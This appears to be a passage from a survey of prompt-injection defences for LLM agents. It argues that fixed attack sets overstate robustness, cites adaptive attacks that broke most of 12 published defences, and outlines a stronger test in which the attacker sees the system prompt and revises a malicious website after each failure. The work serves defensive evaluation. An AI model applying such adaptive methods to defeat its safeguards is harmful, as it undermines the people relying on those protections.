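Most of these success rates come from attacks that the researchers chose in advance. If a defence blocks 98 of 100 known attacks, a fixed test would show a 2% success rate, but an attacker who tries all 100 would get through. The attacker could also study the defence and write a new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, some of which were only instructions in a prompt. They broke most of the defences over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority.

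Some defences in this section were tested much harder than others. Anthropic's testers made attempts over months and had a financial incentive to succeed. TurnGate's attacker could change its approach when blocked, but it used the same search method that had produced the training data. Ma and colleagues included attacks written by people, but not ones designed to defeat the defence being tested.

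AAS has faced the least testing. A fair test would give the attacker the full system prompt and let it revise the website after each failure. It would also give the agent tasks in which the user really needs a sensitive action. The original result would be much more convincing if the attack success rate stayed near zero and the agent still completed those tasks.
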